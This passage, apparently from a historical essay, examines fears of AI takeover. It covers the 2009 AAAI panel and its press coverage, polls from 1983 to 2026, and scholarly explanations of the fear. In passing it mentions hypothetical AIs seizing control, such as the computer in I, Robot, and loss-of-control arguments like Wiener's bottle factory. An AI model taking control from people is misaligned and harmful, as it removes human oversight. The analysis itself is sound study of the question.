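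Neither story includes a machine that does harm while following its instructions. Some other films did, such as *I, Robot* (2004), in which a central computer concludes from Asimov's laws that it must take control of people to protect them from themselves. The computer still needs an army of robots, and the hero still defeats it. Films about falling wages, or about people in a country gradually losing the ability to run their own electricity grid, would have been harder to sell.

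The films made the idea of a takeover familiar, but they also made it easy to dismiss. Pinker, Whitby and Oliver objected that people were projecting human ambition onto machines, and this objection applies well to Skynet and Agent Smith. But rejecting those characters as fantasy does not answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which has no ambitions. Joy told Markoff that many people had not taken the dangers seriously because they had looked at them as science fiction.

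### The AI association's panel, 2008–2009

By 2008 the researchers' professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had decided to respond. It set up a panel on long-term futures, led by AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on rules for moving genes between organisms. The panel included none of the people who had made the takeover argument well known, such as Joy, Warwick, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whereas Hofstadter had left out people who doubted that machines could think.

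*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published that August, presented the panel's findings. The panel members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They also wanted research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help study how likely one was.

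These recommendations are somewhat inconsistent, because it was too early to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion if researchers still had to define one before they could judge its likelihood. The interim report also does not explain why the scientists were comfortable. It comes closest when it mentions that AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, and that there was no emergency like the one in 1975, when biologists had suspended some of their own experiments.

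The panel made more proposals about nearer-term problems. It discussed criminals who might use AI to study their victims patiently and in secret, machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, legal liability when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, and machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing.

The members were not unanimous either. David McAllester chaired the group that dealt with loss of control. A computer scientist who knew him wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009) that McAllester believed the singularity would definitely happen eventually and could come within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first converse easily with computers, and that a "chain reaction" of self-improving machines would come later.

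Horvitz, Selman and six other panellists presented their work in Pasadena on 15 July at the field's main international conference, according to its programme (IJCAI, 2009). Ten days later *The New York Times* ran its story under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", but the reporter wrote that the researchers had generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and were worried about criminals, lost jobs and robots that can kill on their own. Newser's much shorter *Experts Fear Robots Will Outsmart Humans* (2009) had the same mismatch, since its text called runaway superintelligence unlikely. Campbell's *Smart machines* (2009), in *New Scientist*, opened with an invasion led by intelligent machines.

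The London *Times* gave the most alarming account. *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009) described a "secret meeting" and said the scientists feared that the nightmares of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* could come true. The meeting had been private, but the panel had since discussed it at a conference. *The New York Times* had reported that some computer viruses were so hard to exterminate that they had reached a "cockroach" stage. Arlidge's opening paragraphs instead said that the computer systems doing society's work had become as indestructible as cockroaches. The article mentioned only much further down that the scientists had dismissed the singularity as fanciful.

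The news stories had some basis in fact. The panel had discussed loss of control, and Horvitz told *The New York Times* that computer scientists had to respond to the idea of superintelligent machines. The interim report was also not yet out. But a reader who saw only the headlines would have believed that leading researchers feared something that most of the panel thought improbable.

Researchers soon came to share more of the alarm in the headlines. Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years later, recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Neural networks had made this possible. Many researchers had given up on that approach, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted its success.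 Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, turned the panel's one-year exercise into a study meant to last a century.

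## How many people shared the fear, and how scholars explain it

Few people at the time tried to find out how far the fear had spread beyond researchers and writers, but De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that the machines might one day decide to wipe humanity out. He reported that the result was usually between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against.

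These votes are not a reliable measure of public opinion. People who attend a talk about godlike machines are unusually interested in them, and these audiences had just heard a speaker who was sure that such machines were coming. De Garis gave no head counts. He also assumed that people could build artilects, and he asked what to do about the danger rather than how large it was, so someone who was terrified of artilects but thought them worth the risk would have voted yes.

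De Garis thought the even split would make the coming conflict more bitter. But he also believed that most people were individually torn, and an audience of torn people can split 50–50 without containing two hostile camps.

### Surveys from 1983 to 2012

The survey item from the period that came closest to a question about machine rule was a statement in the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, a Japanese questionnaire: "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots." Respondents rate each of its 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For *Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction*, Nomura, Kanda and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 400 Japanese students between November 2005 and March 2006.

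They published the answers to that statement only as part of a total, which also covered four statements about robots with emotions, robots that become living beings, depending on robots too much, and robots as a bad influence on children. The students' average total was about 16 on a scale from 5 to 25. Someone who was undecided about everything would score 15, so the students were only very slightly worried. A student could also score 16 while strongly disagreeing that robots would dominate society. And because the statement is a prediction, someone who looked forward to robot rule could agree with it.

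Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 467 people from seven countries for *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007). On the statements about society, average scores ranged from 2.3 out of 5 in the United States to 3.1 in Mexico, where only 21 people took part. About half of the participants came from online groups devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They liked robots more than the others did, so the averages probably understate ordinary people's concern.

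A much larger survey followed in Europe, where interviewers for TNS Opinion & Social's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012) visited 26,751 people in the 27 European Union countries in February and March 2012. The European Commission (2012) announced that 70 per cent had a positive view of robots. But Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reported that many people worried robots could steal jobs, and that the public thought robots needed careful management.

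The view that robots need careful management is poor evidence of a fear of takeover, since people might say the same of cars. The survey did not ask about takeover directly. Interviewers also began by describing a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks, such as a robot cleaner or a co-worker on the factory floor. Few people would expect a robot cleaner to take control of humanity. Robohub reported that 87 per cent of respondents had never used a robot, so most had no experience to draw on.

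American surveys asked mostly about work. According to GovAI's *Trend across time*, the National Science Foundation asked the public eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. None of these surveys measured what share of the public feared that machines would take control when Joy's essay appeared.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

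Newspapers are a rough substitute for the missing polls. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers everything *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million articles. Fast and Horvitz found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

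The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI was at its lowest in 1995 and began to climb steeply only in late 2009, almost a decade after Joy's essay. Fast and Horvitz were unsure why, but noted that the climb followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about Horvitz's panel. They quote a 2009 article about the panel's debate over limits on research as an example of concern about loss of control, although most of the panel had wanted to reassure people.

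The method is weak evidence of how many people shared the fear, because it counts how often an idea appears, not how many people believe it. The workers also found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. A mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two workers to agree removed those errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases.

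They also trained a program to recognise the concern and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit. They found a similar rise there between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was not limited to one newspaper. The Reddit results do not show what the site's users, let alone the public, thought in 2000.

### Polls in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 pollsters were asking directly about machine rule. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August of that year, which asked how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". The headline figure of 69 per cent combines the 21 per cent who were extremely concerned, the 20 per cent who were very concerned and the 28 per cent who were somewhat concerned. Without the last group, it would have been 41 per cent. A quarter of respondents were not concerned at all.

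Another survey that summer gave a far lower number. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and 57 per cent rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. When Pew asked this group for their main reasons, in their own words, only 17 per cent named loss of human control, or about 10 per cent of all the adults surveyed. More of the group, 27 per cent, said that AI would erode human abilities and connections, a fear closer to Whitby and Oliver's cultural reliance than to Warwick's tyranny.

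Both results can be right, because many people worry about machines dominating humans when a pollster mentions it, but few think of it unprompted. The two surveys took place in the same country within two months of each other, so public opinion had little time to change. If wording alone can turn 10 per cent into 69 per cent, a difference between polls taken twenty years apart may also come from wording. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* also notes that the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting, which is another reason for caution.

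Headlines add to the confusion. In September 2026 several outlets covered what appears to have been a single poll by Politico. One headline described Americans as fearful (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026) and another described them as terrified (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of those surveyed saw a moderate risk, which does not necessarily mean they were terrified.

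Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That figure may include people who fear something other than a takeover, such as terrorists using AI to design a plague. The poll also found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

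Other polls asked what should be done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, a milder position than Joy's. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described an October poll in which eight in ten respondents wanted AI kept under human control. Many of them may have been stating a preference without expecting AI to escape it.

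Changes over time are easier to trust when pollsters repeat a question. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. No repeated question allows a similar comparison between 2000 and 2026. In a 2015 poll for the British Science Association, cited by Fast and Horvitz, one in three people believed that the rise of AI was a threat to humanity, but that poll was British and its question was different again.

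### Mistaking machines for people

Scholars have been more interested in why people hold the fear than in how many do. In March 1995, at a workshop at Tufts University near Boston, a group that included scientists and journalists discussed a future in which machines made all the critical decisions and inevitably decided that humanity was not worth supporting. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested this might not happen, somebody called him "conservative". Bryson and Kime told this story in their 1998 paper *Just Another Artifact* and asked what could lead even computer scientists to think AI endangers society.

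Bryson and Kime published a revised answer, *Just an Artifact*, in 2011. They argue that ethics holds societies together, and that it works mostly because people feel obliged to those they identify with, such as relatives and neighbours. People have long defined themselves by what separates them from other animals, especially language, mathematics and reason. Because computers can now do some of these things, people identify with them too readily and assume that a clever machine must have the rest of human nature, including the desire for power.

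This extends the charge that writers project human motives onto machines by explaining why people would do so more with computers than with steam engines. On this account, enthusiasts who hope that robots will carry human culture to the stars are making the same mistake as people who expect robots to enslave us. Bryson and Kime thought the real danger was that the people in charge of AI would misuse it, as they might misuse weapons or political systems.

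Neither paper presented data, and the earlier one was, in its own words, "primarily speculative". But the authors expected direct experience of AI to correct people's intuitions, and surveys give some idea of whether it has. In the 2012 European survey, 88 per cent of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 68 per cent of people without it. Experience might explain the gap, but people who already like robots are also more likely to buy one.

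The idea that familiarity calms people fits less well with opinion over time, because attitudes worsened as robots and AI spread. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, compared three European surveys with 80,396 participants in total. Between 2012 and 2017, the average view of robots fell from 6.2 to 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 9, and comfort with having a robot's help at work fell from 5.1 to 4.2. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reported that by the second of these surveys, positive views had dropped to 82 per cent among people with experience of robots and to 60 per cent among the rest. American liberals also grew more worried about AI in the years when chatbots became an everyday tool.

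Bryson and Kime could reply that chatbots use language fluently, which encourages people to identify with them and so causes the trouble. That may be true, but a theory that predicts less fear from some kinds of experience and more from others needs a separate measure of how strongly people identify with machines, and neither paper provides one.

One of their examples also weakens their argument. In 1988 a program known as the Internet worm copied itself from machine to machine and disabled many of them. Bryson and Kime point out that such worms no more intend to crowd out other programs than a bomb intends to destroy a city. This is correct, but the worm disabled the computers without any such intention. Misplaced identification might explain why people fear power-hungry robots, but it does not explain the fear of machines that carry out bad instructions, like Wiener's bottle factory.

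### A religious pattern

The religious scholar Robert Geraci proposed a different explanation in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian writers of apocalypses saw the world as a struggle between good and evil and felt alienated from it. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect world, where the faithful would live in new, purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, where the body is weak and death is the enemy. In these books, evolution, rather than God, guarantees the new world, and people enter it by moving their minds into machines.

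De Garis provides some of the best evidence for this view. He predicted that Cosmism would become a "scientist's religion" for people who reject traditional faiths but still feel religious impulses, and that its followers would feel they were building gods. In a 2009 remark that Bryson and Kime quote, Horvitz compared the appeal of technologists' "almost religious visions" to that of the Rapture, the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven.

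The pattern fits the enthusiasts much better than the opponents. Joy expected no salvation from robots and wanted international inspectors to prevent their arrival, whereas believers in a promised apocalypse don't usually try to stop it. Some of the resemblance may also come from the subject, since any forecast of sudden and complete change, even a sober forecast of nuclear war, has an old world, a break and a new world.

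If hope of salvation shaped the forecasts, one would expect forecasters to predict human-level AI just within their own lifetimes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this tendency in 95 forecasts and did not find it. However, more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it looks less like faith than a habit of choosing dates soon enough to interest people but distant enough to spare the forecaster embarrassment.

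### Frankenstein and his robots

Isaac Asimov, who invented the three laws of robotics, blamed literature for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker. He called this fear the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, and wrote many of his stories against it. Fiction offered many examples. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill almost everybody.

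The name describes the fear but doesn't explain why such stories appeal to people. If the stories cause the fear, people who grow up with different ones should be less afraid. Bartneck and colleagues observed that robots take over the world less often in Japanese fiction than in Western fiction. In Japanese comics, a good robot may fight a human villain or another robot. Yet on the statements about society, their Japanese participants averaged 2.6 and their American participants 2.3, so the Japanese were, if anything, more worried. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups contained many Aibo fans. The results don't support Asimov's explanation, but they are only weak evidence against it.

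Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal published a more systematic study of such stories in 2019. They examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer | Losing one's human identity |
| A life without work | Becoming obsolete |
| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer needing one another |
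| Power over others | Machines turning against their owners |

In their account, the two columns differ in whether humans keep control. An army of robots is attractive as long as it obeys. This describes much of the debate around 2000 well. Moravec's long retirement and Kaczynski's useless masses, for example, are the hopeful and fearful versions of the same prediction. But sorting stories into pairs is partly a matter of judgement, and some of the written arguments, such as the one about a galaxy full of paperclips, have no obvious hopeful partner.

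Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then surveyed the British public about the eight ideas, in a study they called *Scary Robots*. People were more excited than worried about only two of the ideas, AI making life easier and AI extending life. The other two hopes caused more concern than excitement. So hopes and fears did not balance in people's reactions, though they may in books. A quarter of those surveyed thought that AI meant robots, which suggests that fiction had some influence.

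The survey also points to a simpler source of anxiety, which is that people felt they had no control over how AI developed. They believed that corporations or governments were too powerful, or that nobody could stop technology. People can have this fear without confusing machines with humans or having read *Frankenstein*.

### What an explanation can prove

Even if one of these explanations of the fear were completely right, machines might still take control. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and benzene molecules are in fact rings, even though dreams are a very poor way to learn chemistry.

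Explaining why people hold a belief should lower confidence in it if the fact that they hold it was being used as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and then hears an expert warn of it. If the expert would give the warning 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, the chance rises to about 31 per cent. Now suppose the person learns that the expert loves disaster films and would give the warning 80 per cent of the time in either case. The warning then provides no evidence, and the chance returns to 10 per cent. It does not fall to zero, because an unreliable warning is not evidence that the danger is absent.

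How much it matters where a fear came from depends on the kind of argument behind it. The odds of survival that Joy took from Leslie and Kurzweil were largely personal judgements, so it is reasonable to ask what might have influenced them. Anyone can check the steps in Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and it would be just as good or bad if he had got it from a film. The polls are weaker evidence of danger than either. Most respondents learned about AI from the news, fiction and one another, so their views were not formed independently.

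A critic who explains a belief by a motive has to show that the motive would have produced the belief whatever the evidence was. This also applies to explanations of why some people were not afraid, such as AI researchers with funding to protect, or sceptics who may have enjoyed feeling more level-headed than everyone else. It is hardest to show for people who changed their minds for a reason they could name, as many AI researchers did after 2009.
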